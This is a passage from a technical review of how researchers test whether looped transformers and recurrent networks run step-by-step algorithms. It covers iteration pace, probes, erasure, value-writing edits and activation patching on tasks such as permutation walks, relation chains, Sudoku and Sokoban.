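| 32 elements, measured | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | |
| 64 elements, $pT/n$ | | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 64 elements, measured | | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The pace, a single number measured once, predicts eleven of the twelve accuracies to within 0.03. The exception is the 64-element input after 48 iterations, where the correct answers should have spread well past position 32, the last position that occurred in training. The pace predicts when the network reaches a position, but not whether its computation still works there.

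If the loop was too short to finish, extra iterations should also help on an input of the same length. The networks trained on the logarithmic schedule can be used to test this, because that schedule gave them only about eight iterations for 32 elements. The table shows their average accuracy as the loop runs longer.

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
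| Permutations of four objects, 32 elements | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The same, 64 elements | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Addition modulo 60, 32 elements | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

In the first row, doubling the iterations from 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.97. The input and weights were the same, so the network must have been partway through a computation after 8 iterations. If it had already finished a shortcut, more iterations would not have helped. A pace of 2 elements per iteration also predicts 16 iterations for 32 elements. For 64 elements it predicts 32 iterations, but accuracy peaked at 24 and reached only 0.66.

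All three rows then decline, with addition modulo 60 falling from 0.74 after 16 iterations to 0.05 after 48. This suggests stopping the loop after $\lceil n/p \rceil$ iterations, with $p$ measured on training lengths. For networks with a pace of 2 on 48-element inputs, this rule gives 24 iterations, whereas the training schedule would give 9. Zhang and colleagues report that the rule came close to the best accuracy achievable with any number of iterations, while the schedule fell far short. Nobody has yet tried the rule on the walks of Sesodia and colleagues, who leave open whether their four-iteration network would walk further if the loop ran longer.

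#### What the decline means

A network may have run the algorithm even if its accuracy declines in later iterations. The networks of Zhou and colleagues answered 100% of 32-symbol test sequences correctly at iteration 32, 61% at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64. The training loss applied only at the last iteration, so the networks were never trained to keep an answer. When the loss applied to one randomly chosen position per example, which might have been solved many iterations earlier, the networks kept 99.8% of their final answers at iteration 64. Varying the number of training iterations also helped. Networks trained with a random number of spare iterations between zero and eight were right 86% of the time at iteration 64, compared with 30% for networks always trained with four.

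Another common stopping rule halts the loop when the hidden state stops changing. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) warns against this for language models trained with a fixed number of iterations. In a model trained with two iterations, the direction of the hidden state settled as the loop ran longer, but the prediction loss got worse. The study found that settling became a usable sign of a stable output when the number of iterations varied during training.

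Some designs, including the Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues, halt each position separately and keep its state fixed from then on. Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer became correct. Even in the networks that kept 99.8% of their answers, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to 4.1%. Waiting two more iterations before freezing restored it to 99.8%. Later positions apparently depend on updates that an earlier position receives after its own answer is ready, so knowing when a step's result can be read doesn't tell us when the network has finished with it. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether those updates change the stored value or only some signal about timing.

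### Two algorithms, one set of outputs

Researchers matched network depth to algorithm steps before anyone tried it on looped transformers in this detail. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used an untied 12-layer transformer on the linear-regression task described earlier. Earlier work had proposed that each layer performs one step of gradient descent. Fu and colleagues compared that with Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{\top}X$:

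$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^{\top} y.$$

For each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output layer to predict the answer from that layer's state. They then measured how similar its prediction errors across a sequence were to those of an algorithm stopped after $k$ steps. The layer's best match is the $k$ with the highest similarity. From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton's method steps rose by about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps rose exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of those steps.

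A little algebra explains why both algorithms could fit. Rearranging Newton's update gives

$$I - S M_{k+1} = (I - S M_k)^2,$$

so the remaining error factor is squared at each step. Gradient descent that starts from zero with step size $\eta$ multiplies its error by $I - \eta S$ at each step. If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, then its estimate after $k$ steps is identical to that of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. Three more steps of Newton's method equal eight times as many steps of gradient descent. (Fu and colleagues started from a multiple of $S$, so in their comparison the match is only approximate.) The outputs can't decide between two such algorithms, because each produces the other's predictions on a different schedule. Only the pace differs, and a constant number of steps per layer is far more plausible than a number that multiplies by eight.

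They also changed the inputs so that some directions varied much more than others. This slowed gradient descent, which needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 steps, as it had on the easier inputs.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent but weaker evidence for Newton's method. A related algorithm, BFGS, also matched at a steady pace, and the researchers claim only that the network approximates some method that uses curvature. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses one layer per step plus eight extra layers, so a 12-layer network could run only four steps. The trained network matched about 21, so it can't have learned that construction. The newly trained output layers may also have done some of the computation themselves, as flexible probes can.

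### Predicting the wrong answer

Fu and colleagues compared errors because all good algorithms agree on the correct answer. The strictest version of this test uses a single mistake. Suppose the correct walk is 3, 11, 6, 2, 9, but after two hops the output layer gives node 5 instead of 6. If the arrow from 5 leads to 14, a network that applies the step to its own state should give 14 next and continue along the wrong part of the cycle from there. Few other methods would produce 14, so a match would be strong evidence that the network updates its previous result.

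Liang and colleagues ran this test on a looped transformer with input injection that follows chains of relations, one relation per iteration. The model had been trained on chains of up to 11 relations, and they tested it on 64 chains of 19 relations and 64 of 29.

| | 19 relations | 29 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with a wrong intermediate answer | 21 | 64 |
| Average iteration of the first error | 13 | 8 |
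| Next answer follows from the wrong one | 0 | 2 |
| Some later intermediate answer is correct | 2 | 22 |
| All intermediate answers correct after the first return | 0 | 0 |

The prediction failed almost completely. In the longer chains, however, the network's top answer at the first error had an average probability of only about 0.035, so the decoded entity was just the most probable of many unlikely ones. Applying the next relation to it is a poor test of the step, because the state hardly represented that entity. The result is better evidence of how the network fails. Its hidden state seems to lose the current value altogether and rarely replaces it with a definite wrong one.

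The overall error rates are also evidence against occasional independent slips. If the network failed on each relation beyond the eleventh with a fixed probability $h$, it would correctly answer a share $(1-h)^m$ of chains with $m$ such relations. It answered 100% of chains correctly at 11 relations and 70.3% at 19, which gives $h \approx 4.3\%$ and predicts 45% at 29, but the measured figure was 1.6%. On the longest chains, the first error came at about the eighth iteration on average, well within the range the network had trained on, so the extra relations in the prompt must have disturbed even the early steps.

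A fair test of the strict prediction needs a state that clearly holds a wrong value. Networks may rarely produce such a state on their own, but an experimenter can write a wrong value into the state.

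## Does the network use the variable a probe finds?

Probes, the logit lens and convergence times show what a hidden state encodes and when, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, an experimenter edits the part of the state that a probe reads and checks whether the later iterations and the answer change as the algorithm predicts. The edit can erase the variable or set it to a different value.

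### Erasing a variable

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state $z$ by a weight vector $w$, so it responds only to how far the state extends in one direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, this edit removes the direction:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The edit subtracts the state's component along $\hat{w}$, whose size is $z \cdot \hat{w}$. Afterwards $z' \cdot \hat{w} = 0$ on every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. The part of the state perpendicular to $\hat{w}$ stays the same.

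Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The first stores a variable A and the second stores an unrelated variable B. The ideal probe for A has $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, and removing this direction sets the first number to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. But if A and B usually had the same value in the probe's training data, the probe might learn to use both numbers, with $\hat{w} = (0.8, 0.6)$. It would still predict A correctly on every state, because 0.8 is larger than 0.6.

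| State (A, B) | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |

Removing the learned direction nearly erases B as well as A when the two agree, but leaves most of A in place when they differ. Even if a probe has perfect accuracy, removing its direction can therefore miss the target variable on some inputs and damage an unrelated one on others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that this is hard to avoid. Even in a setup designed to make a probe learn only its target's features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features.

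Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the erasure test in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on that property.

A network may store a variable along several directions, so removing one is often not enough. Experimenters usually train a new probe on the edited states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. Each round removes more of the state, and any large enough change to a hidden state will hurt performance, so they have to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. On the permutation walk, a probe for the current node has 16 weight vectors, one per node, in a state of 256 numbers. Removing 16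 random directions removes a sixteenth of the state's squared length on average. Removing the probe's directions may remove much more, so a stricter control also matches the size of the change.

It also helps to check whether the edit changed other properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) scores each edit on how completely it changes the target property and on how little it changes separate probes' readings of other properties. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that scores 1.0 on the first and 0.5 on the second gets 0.67.

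*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used erasure to test whether models use a removal signal that probes find. The prompts list the objects in each box and then describe an object being removed or added. The researchers trained probes for the removal at the token that names the object and the token that names the box, then erased each probe's directions one layer at a time. An erasure succeeded if the model listed the removed object again and still listed the box's other objects. Only erasing the signal at the object's token had this effect. The researchers concluded that the models rely on a general mark that an object has been removed, not one that ties the removal to a particular box.

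### Rule violations in Sudoku

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) ran the erasure test on a network closer to a looped transformer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and two hidden states, each updated by its own four-layer block, whose weights are reused at every step. In each round, the low-level block runs twice, then the high-level block runs once on the result. Two rounds make a segment, and the network runs up to 16 segments and can give a complete answer after each one.

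The network's early answers on Sudoku often break the rules. A method that repairs its mistakes would need to locate them, so Rodrigues and Kang used probes to test whether the network's state encodes if a cell's current digit also appears elsewhere in its row, column or 3×3 box. They fitted the probes on 32,400 cells and tested them on 8,100 others. The row probe's accuracy on the high-level state rose from 74.1% after the first segment to 88.3% after the last, and the column and box probes did about as well.

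Probe accuracy could rise over the iterations because the network gets better at tracking its errors, but it could also rise without that improvement. Violations probably become rarer as the network corrects its answer, and a probe that always answers "no violation" is more accurate when violations are rare.

In the erasure test, removing the probe directions barely changed the share of correct cells, and changed it no more than removing random directions did. The network does depend on the high-level state as a whole, because setting all of it to zero in every segment lowered accuracy by 19.3 percentage points from 81.8%.

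Rodrigues and Kang then tried a method that doesn't require choosing a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2,048 features for a state of 512 numbers. They set the most strongly active features to zero, rebuilt the state from the rest and let the computation continue. If the computation depended mainly on a small group of features, removing the most active ones should disrupt it more than removing the same number at random.

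| Features removed | Strongest features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

The numbers are changes in Sudoku cell accuracy, in percentage points. Removing the strongest features did clearly more damage only when the researchers removed 16. When they removed 50, the results were also about equal on a maze task and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of varied grid puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the hidden state and that neither method isolates a small set of important features.

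The autoencoder results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The edit replaces the state with the autoencoder's inexact reconstruction, and the table compares the outcome with an untouched run, so the drops include the effect of reconstruction error. Removing 50 features drawn at random from the whole dictionary did as much damage as removing the 50 strongest. This is surprising unless most of the damage came from the reconstruction, because 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, and a random 50 would include only about six that were active more often. It is also unclear why removing 32 features should hurt three times as much as removing 50.

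A second version of the network gives more reason for suspicion. Standard training backpropagates only through the last update of each state in a segment. Rodrigues and Kang wondered whether this prevents localized features from forming, so they trained a version that backpropagates through every update in the segment. Removing the strongest 50 features lowered this version's score by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. A run with a reconstructed state and no features removed would show how much of the drop comes from reconstruction error.

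### What a null result leaves open

The probe experiment doesn't have this problem, but its null result still has several possible explanations. The simplest is that the network doesn't use the variable. Rule violations follow from the digits the network has chosen, so a linear probe could detect them even if no later computation used them.

The removal may also have left information about violations in the states. The weights of the row, column and box probes pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so all three mostly detected one general signal of conflict. But probes for the same variable trained with different random seeds were less similar, with a cosine of about 0.71. Removing one probe's direction leaves another with $\sqrt{1 - 0.71^2} \approx 70\%$ of the length of its weight vector, so it may still be able to detect violations. Training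 a new probe on the edited states would test this. If the new probe succeeds, the null result is weak evidence about whether the network uses the variable.

A linear removal also can't erase information that only a nonlinear probe can read. This matters little on Sudoku, where small neural network probes were less than one point better than linear probes on average. On mazes they were up to 17.4 points better at reading some path properties from the low-level state, with the largest gains on whether the path connects the start to the goal.

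The network may also keep a copy of the variable elsewhere. The row probe was right 88.2% of the time on the low-level state, almost exactly as often as on the high-level one, so erasing violations from one state would leave them in the other. Different cells also carry related information, since two cells in a row with the same digit are both in violation. The network can also recompute what the experimenter erased. Its low-level block receives the puzzle at every update, and even without the puzzle, the network could compare the digits again. Any looped transformer with input injection can do the same, so an experimenter should erase the variable at every iteration and at every position that might hold it.

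Finally, the performance measure may be too coarse to show the damage. On mazes, zeroing the whole high-level state in every segment lowered the share of correct tokens by only 0.8 percentage points, because most tokens copy the layout of the maze. The share of mazes with a valid path fell by 32.5 percentage points.

### Testing what a connection carries

One way around the problem of finding the right direction is to edit the connections between positions. Information moves from one position to another only through attention, so an experimenter can change what one position reads from another without changing the hidden state there. The researchers behind *Represented Is Not Computed* did this in an untied ten-layer transformer trained on base conversion. The prompt gives a number $N$ up to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and the network must output the digit at that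 position:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient $N/B^D$ is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder of 15 after division by 16 is 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by $B$. Three training runs averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

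The probe results supported the algorithm. At the last position in the prompt, which holds the digit $D$, a linear regression recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient, before and after rounding, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.96. But for the quotients at that position, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and 1.

If the network follows the algorithm in stages, the positions that write the answer should read the quotient from the position of $D$. The researchers first blocked this connection at layers 2 to 9 (counting from 0), and 91% of answers were still correct. When they also blocked it at layer 1, only 35% were correct. The quotient was easiest to decode after layer 2, so the network's most important reading happened before that point.

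Blocking a connection shows that it matters but not what information it carries, and it can put the network in a state that never occurs in training. The researchers therefore also replaced what the answer positions read from the position of $D$, at every layer, with what those positions would have read there in a different run, called the donor. The run that receives the replacement is called the receiver.

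Suppose the receiver is the example above, and the donor has $N = 300$ with the same base and digit position. The donor's quotient is 18.75, which rounds down to 18 and gives the digit 2. If the answer positions read the quotient, the patched network should output 2. If they read only the digit position, which is 1 in both runs, it should still output 15. In the experiment, the network always kept the receiver's answer when the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When the donor differed only in $D$, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The connection therefore carried the digit position, but no information about the quotient that affected the answer.

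This is stronger evidence against use than a failed erasure, because it doesn't depend on the probe having found the right direction. It is also narrower, because the researchers tested one connection, and they caution that the network may still carry out the division at the answer positions. A search for a smaller set of connections that could still do the task also gave evidence against use. With about a fifth of its connections, the network answered 93.4% of questions correctly, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the answer positions mostly by separate routes.

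The paper suggests that the quotient may have been so readable because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Operations that help to combine $N$, $B$ and $D$ at the answer positions may produce similar combinations elsewhere, where nothing uses them. A looped transformer also reuses its weights at every iteration, so it may produce even more of these unused combinations.

### Writing in a new value

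Erasing a variable predicts only that performance will get worse, which many kinds of damage could cause. Writing in a new value predicts a specific outcome, as in the earlier example of a walk that mistakes node 6 for node 5. An experimenter can create that mistake with the probe's weight vectors for the two nodes:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(w_5 - w_6),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A network that uses this variable should then follow the arrow from node 5.

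In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is not a transformer, but it also loops, running its three recurrent layers three times with the same weights before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure.

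Bush and colleagues probed the hidden state for two variables on every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable is one of four directions or "never". The network's state has the same grid layout as the puzzle, so the probe for a square reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for it. They compared this with a probe that reads the raw puzzle at the same square. Most squares are "never", so they used F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the five values.

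For box pushes, a probe on the network's second layer had an average F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe on the raw puzzle. When the probes could also read the eight neighbouring squares, the raw-puzzle score rose to 0.52, but the second-layer score rose only to 0.95. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square at that square, and a probe can't easily build the plan from the nearby layout.

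The plans also improved from one iteration to the next. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 iterations before it acted, and over those iterations the decoded plans predicted the agent's later behavior increasingly well. In a separate set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor that it would need later. It could solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but had to stand still for three moves to do the same with the longest. This is expected if the plan grows by a limited distance per iteration.

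To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares on the short route before every move, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of about the same length.

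| Route changed | Layer edited | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random control vectors succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six rows, probably because these levels offer only two routes and almost any disturbance on the short one can push the agent onto the other. Their success varied widely from vector to vector. The probe vectors did much better in most rows, but in the first layer they changed the box's route only 25 percentage points more often than the random vectors did.

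A second experiment is harder to explain as disruption. Bush and colleagues collected 200 of the corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Writing the right direction into the plan made it solve many of them. Disruption might easily make an agent take a worse route, but it is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle it otherwise fails. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, writing in the agent's route worked well, but writing in the box's route did no better than random vectors.

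### The same variable on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and tested it on standard difficult levels instead of ones built for the purpose. They used a more careful edit. Adding a fixed vector changes a state even if it already has the desired value, so they looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score $p \cdot h$ for a chosen direction to at least $\alpha$:

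$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

Suppose $p = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the state is (1, −1), so the score is 0.2. To raise the score to 2, the edit adds $1.8p$, which changes the state to (2.44, 0.08). If the score were already above 2, the edit would do nothing. The scores for the other directions were also set to zero.

| Variable | Probe's F1 (%) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
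|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits to the next box worked less often. Edits to box directions worked far more often than either. Many of the failures with boxes happened when the new direction would have trapped the box, for example against a wall. The best-case column allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. This measure is generous because each case gets three attempts.

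The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own direction, which Bush and colleagues could change in over 90% of cases and Taufeeque and colleagues in only 7%. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the two routes lead to the same boxes and targets, so the plan for the boxes doesn't determine which one the agent takes. Taufeeque and colleagues could also choose the agent's path by editing its direction on a handmade level with one box and two equally good paths. They suggest that the network follows its plan for the boxes first and the agent's direction second. The edits also differed, as Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, while Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along the whole short route and had much less success with the agent's route without this step.

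Editing one square leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the state contains contradictory information, which Taufeeque and colleagues give as a possible reason for some of the failures. They also found that when they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The network sees the puzzle again at every move, so it can repair an edited value. An edit may therefore fail to last even if the network uses the value.

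These experiments show that the plan affects the agent's moves, but not how one iteration turns a partial plan into a longer one. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights that do this. They found that particular channels of the hidden state store future moves and that the weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position. The weights extend the plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few moves, which lets a different route form.

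## What does moving a hidden state between runs show?

To write a new value into a hidden state, an experimenter has to know how the network encodes that value. Activation patching avoids this requirement by copying a state that the network produced itself. For a looped transformer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a receiver (the run to change) and a donor (the run to copy from).
2. Choose an iteration and one or more input positions.
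3. Run the donor and save its hidden state at those positions after that iteration.
4. Run the receiver to the same point and overwrite its state at those positions with the saved vectors.
5. Let the receiver's remaining iterations run as usual.
6. Compare the answer with what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Moving a hidden state is informative only if some of the receiver's state stays in place. In a loop without input injection, copying every position makes the rest of the run identical to the donor's, so it produces the donor's answer regardless of how the network computes it.

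The donor can be a run on another input, in which case the algorithm predicts a particular wrong answer. It can also be the same run at an earlier or later iteration, which tests whether the state records how far the computation has got. Or it can be a run on an unrelated input picked at random, which is called resampling. Resampling shows which positions and iterations the answer depends on, but it doesn't predict a particular answer. Kohli and colleagues used a random donor to find the shortcut in their 60-hop questions.

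### Two donors for one walk

Suppose the network makes one hop per iteration, and the receiver's prompt lists the cycle 1→4→2→6→3→8→5→7→1 and asks which node is four hops from node 1. The correct walk is 1, 4, 2, 6, 3. After iteration 2, we copy a donor's state into the receiver. The donor could start at node 8 on the same cycle, or at node 1 on a different cycle, 1→3→7→2→5→8→4→6→1. Either donor has reached node 7 by then.

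| | Donor on the same cycle | Donor on a different cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's walk | 8, 5, 7, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 7, 2, 5 |
| Answer if the copied state holds the current node | 4 | 4 |
| Answer if the copied state already holds the donor's answer | 4 | 5 |
| Answer if later iterations ignore the copied state | 3 | 3 |

From node 7, the receiver's cycle leads to 1 and then to 4. If the donor is on the same cycle, 4 is also the donor's answer. A patched run that answers 4 might have continued the walk from node 7, or it might have passed on an answer already in the copied state. If the donor is on a different cycle, the two explanations predict different answers.

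In general, let $\delta$ and $\rho$ be the functions that follow one arrow on the donor's and the receiver's cycle. If both walks start at $s$ and have $H$ hops, and the donor has made $k$ hops when we copy its state, a network that continues from the current node should answer

$$\rho^{H-k}(\delta^{k}(s)).$$

This is the composed node, the result of walking partly on one cycle and partly on the other.

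### What happened on the permutation walk

Sesodia and colleagues ran both tests on five looped transformers with a four-layer block and eight iterations. They used six-hop walks and 400 pairs of prompts with five questions each. They copied the state at the space before the answer and at the answer's first digit. Copying the state only at the space changed the first digit, but the second digit of a two-digit answer matched the donor run's in under a tenth of cases.

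| Run | Same cycle: share of donor's answers | Different cycles: highest share of composed nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, but only from iteration 6 on | 0.19 |
| B and C | 1.00 from iteration 2 on | 0.06 or less |
| D | 0.97 after iteration 2, then at least 0.998 | 0.06 or less |
| E | 0.46 to 0.70 | 0.06 or less |

Random guessing would produce the composed node with probability 1/16, or about 0.06. Run E is hard to interpret because it answered only 76% of these questions correctly without a patch. A looped transformer with a two-layer block and 16 iterations, tested on eight-hop walks, did not produce the composed node more often than chance in any run.

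The same-cycle results show that the network uses the state at these two positions. In runs B, C and D, that state determined almost every answer from iteration 2. The copied state probably didn't contain the finished answer that early, because even on four-hop walks the probes couldn't read the answer before the fourth iteration. In run A, the donor's answer fully replaced the original answer only after iteration 6. A six-hop walk may be finished by then, so that patch may have copied the answer itself.

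The different-cycle results are much weaker, for several possible reasons. One is that the scoring assumes the donor has made exactly $t$ hops after iteration $t$, but these networks needed about two iterations for their first hop on eight-hop walks. Suppose the donor in the example had reached only node 3 after iteration 2. A network that then made three hops on the receiver's cycle would pass through 8 and 5 and answer 7. The scoring would count this as a failure, although the network would have continued the donor's walk correctly. Scoring the same answers against the composed node for one hop fewer would show how much of the failure comes from timing.

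The copied state might also contain parts of the donor's cycle. The answer position can read from the list of arrows at every iteration, so its state may already include some arrows needed later. To test what one such read transfers, Wu and colleagues trained a linear map that makes a frozen network follow one more arrow in an extra iteration. They then paired runs on different graphs so that the arrow from some node C stood at the same place in both prompts but led to D in the donor's graph and E in the receiver's. When they copied only the attention pattern, which determines how strongly the answer position reads from each other position, the receiver answered E in 77.8% of cases. When they copied the attention head's output, it answered D in 80.9% of cases.

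The head's output therefore carried the destination of the donor's arrow. A state copied at the end of an iteration includes everything the network read during that iteration, so any arrows it looked up early would move too. The patched network might then finish the donor's walk on the donor's cycle, or mix the two cycles and reach a node that fits neither. The published results give only the share of composed nodes, so we can't tell which of these happened.

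The state could also encode the next arrow's position in the list instead of the current node. Both lists are shuffled, so the same position would usually hold a different arrow in the receiver's prompt. A network that encodes position could therefore run the algorithm correctly and still fail the different-cycle test.

### Chains of relations

The corresponding test succeeded on the relation chains of Liang and colleagues. The network learned in training where each relation leads, so two runs can use the same facts with different lists of relations. If the state at the answer position holds the current entity, copying that state from a donor run to a receiver run should make the receiver apply its own next relation to the donor's entity.

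Liang and colleagues tested this on a network with input injection, trained on chains of up to 11 relations. They copied the state at the answer position from one run into another before one iteration, ran that iteration and applied the output layer. In chains of 19 relations, the patched network output the predicted entity in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth. These percentages cover only cases where the predicted entity differed from the receiving run's own next entity, which the patched network never output.

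A state copied from a donor run clearly represents a wrong entity, whereas the state behind one of the network's own mistakes may not. The next iteration applied the correct relation to the copied entity. It is also clear when each relation is applied, because this network applies one per iteration. The test covers only one iteration at a time, so it doesn't show that the network would complete the rest of the chain from the copied entity.

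Liang and colleagues found where the network stores its position in the list by moving states between iterations of the same run. When the network was about to apply the sixth relation, they replaced the state at that relation's position with the state from the same position one to four iterations later. The network skipped the sixth relation and applied the seventh in all 58 cases where the two gave different results. When they instead restored the fifth relation's state from the iteration when that relation was due to be applied, the network applied it again, also in all 58 cases. At the fourteenth relation, beyond the training length, both interventions worked in more than 90% of cases. The network stores the current entity at the answer position, while the relations' own states mark which relation comes next. A patch that moves only one of these variables should change only that part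 of the computation.

### Damage that spreads and damage that heals

Zhang and colleagues used resampling to check the pace they had measured on running products. They replaced the state at one position after one iteration, let the remaining iterations run and recorded which answers changed. In both networks they tested this way, the replacement never changed answers at earlier positions. It changed answers at later positions that the network had not yet solved, but not at those it had. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved along the sequence at the pace measured for each network.

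For example, a network that solves two elements per iteration has solved 16 positions after 8 iterations. Damaging position 5 then should not change the answers at positions 6 to 16. The moving boundary is much better evidence for step-by-step work than the convergence time alone. Intact earlier answers are uninformative, because a network whose positions can read only earlier ones would never damage them. When Zhang and colleagues patched parts of the block separately, they found that the first layer's attention carried nearly all the damage between positions, with about ten times the effect of the second layer's attention.

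The effect on the damaged position's own answer depended on the network. The table gives the average damage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the position's state after the network had solved that position.

| Task | Iterations in training, for length $n$ | Damage to the position's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even permutations of five objects | $n$ | 0.02 |
| Permutations of four objects | about $\log_2 n$ | 0.95 |
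| Permutations of four objects | $n/2$ | 0.96 |
| All permutations of five objects | $n$ | 0.99 |

The network in the first row repaired the damage almost completely, whereas the others stored each value once and never corrected it. Zhang and colleagues then moved the hidden states for a stretch of solved positions from a run on input A into a run on input B after 16 iterations. A network for permutations of four objects kept A's answers at 97% to 100% of the positions. The self-repairing network kept A's answers at 2% and returned to B's at 99%. It could recover B's answers only if B's input was still available, for example through input injection.

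A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore ambiguous, because the network may not use the copied state or may have replaced it with a correct one. As with erasure, repeating the patch at every remaining iteration can resolve this ambiguity. Liang and colleagues did this in their other network design, which has no input injection and stores each intermediate entity at the position of its relation. The donor had the same relations but a different start entity. On 64 chains of 14 relations, holding the state at the fifth relation's position to the donor's values produced the donor's final answer in 73.4% of cases and the receiver's own in 12.5%. Because the relations were the same in both runs, this result, like a same-cycle test on the walk, shows that the copied state affects the final answer, but not that the receiver continued the chain from the donor's entity.

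### Moving the state of a whole puzzle

Rodrigues and Kang experimented on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which updates a high-level and a low-level state over 16 segments. The state they copied covered an entire puzzle.

On Sudoku, they first froze one of the two states from a given segment onward. Freezing the high-level state near the start lowered the share of correct cells from 81.8% by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing it a few segments later lowered it by only 2.0 points. Freezing the low-level state barely changed accuracy. Most of the useful change in the high-level state therefore happens early.

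Rodrigues and Kang also moved the high-level state between segments of the same run. Copying a late state into an early segment raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while copying the state from segment 10 into segments 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They take this as a sign that the network steadily refines its solution, but it's weak evidence about what each segment does. Starting from a late state and then running the remaining segments is close to running the loop for longer, so the small gain mostly shows that extra segments help little.

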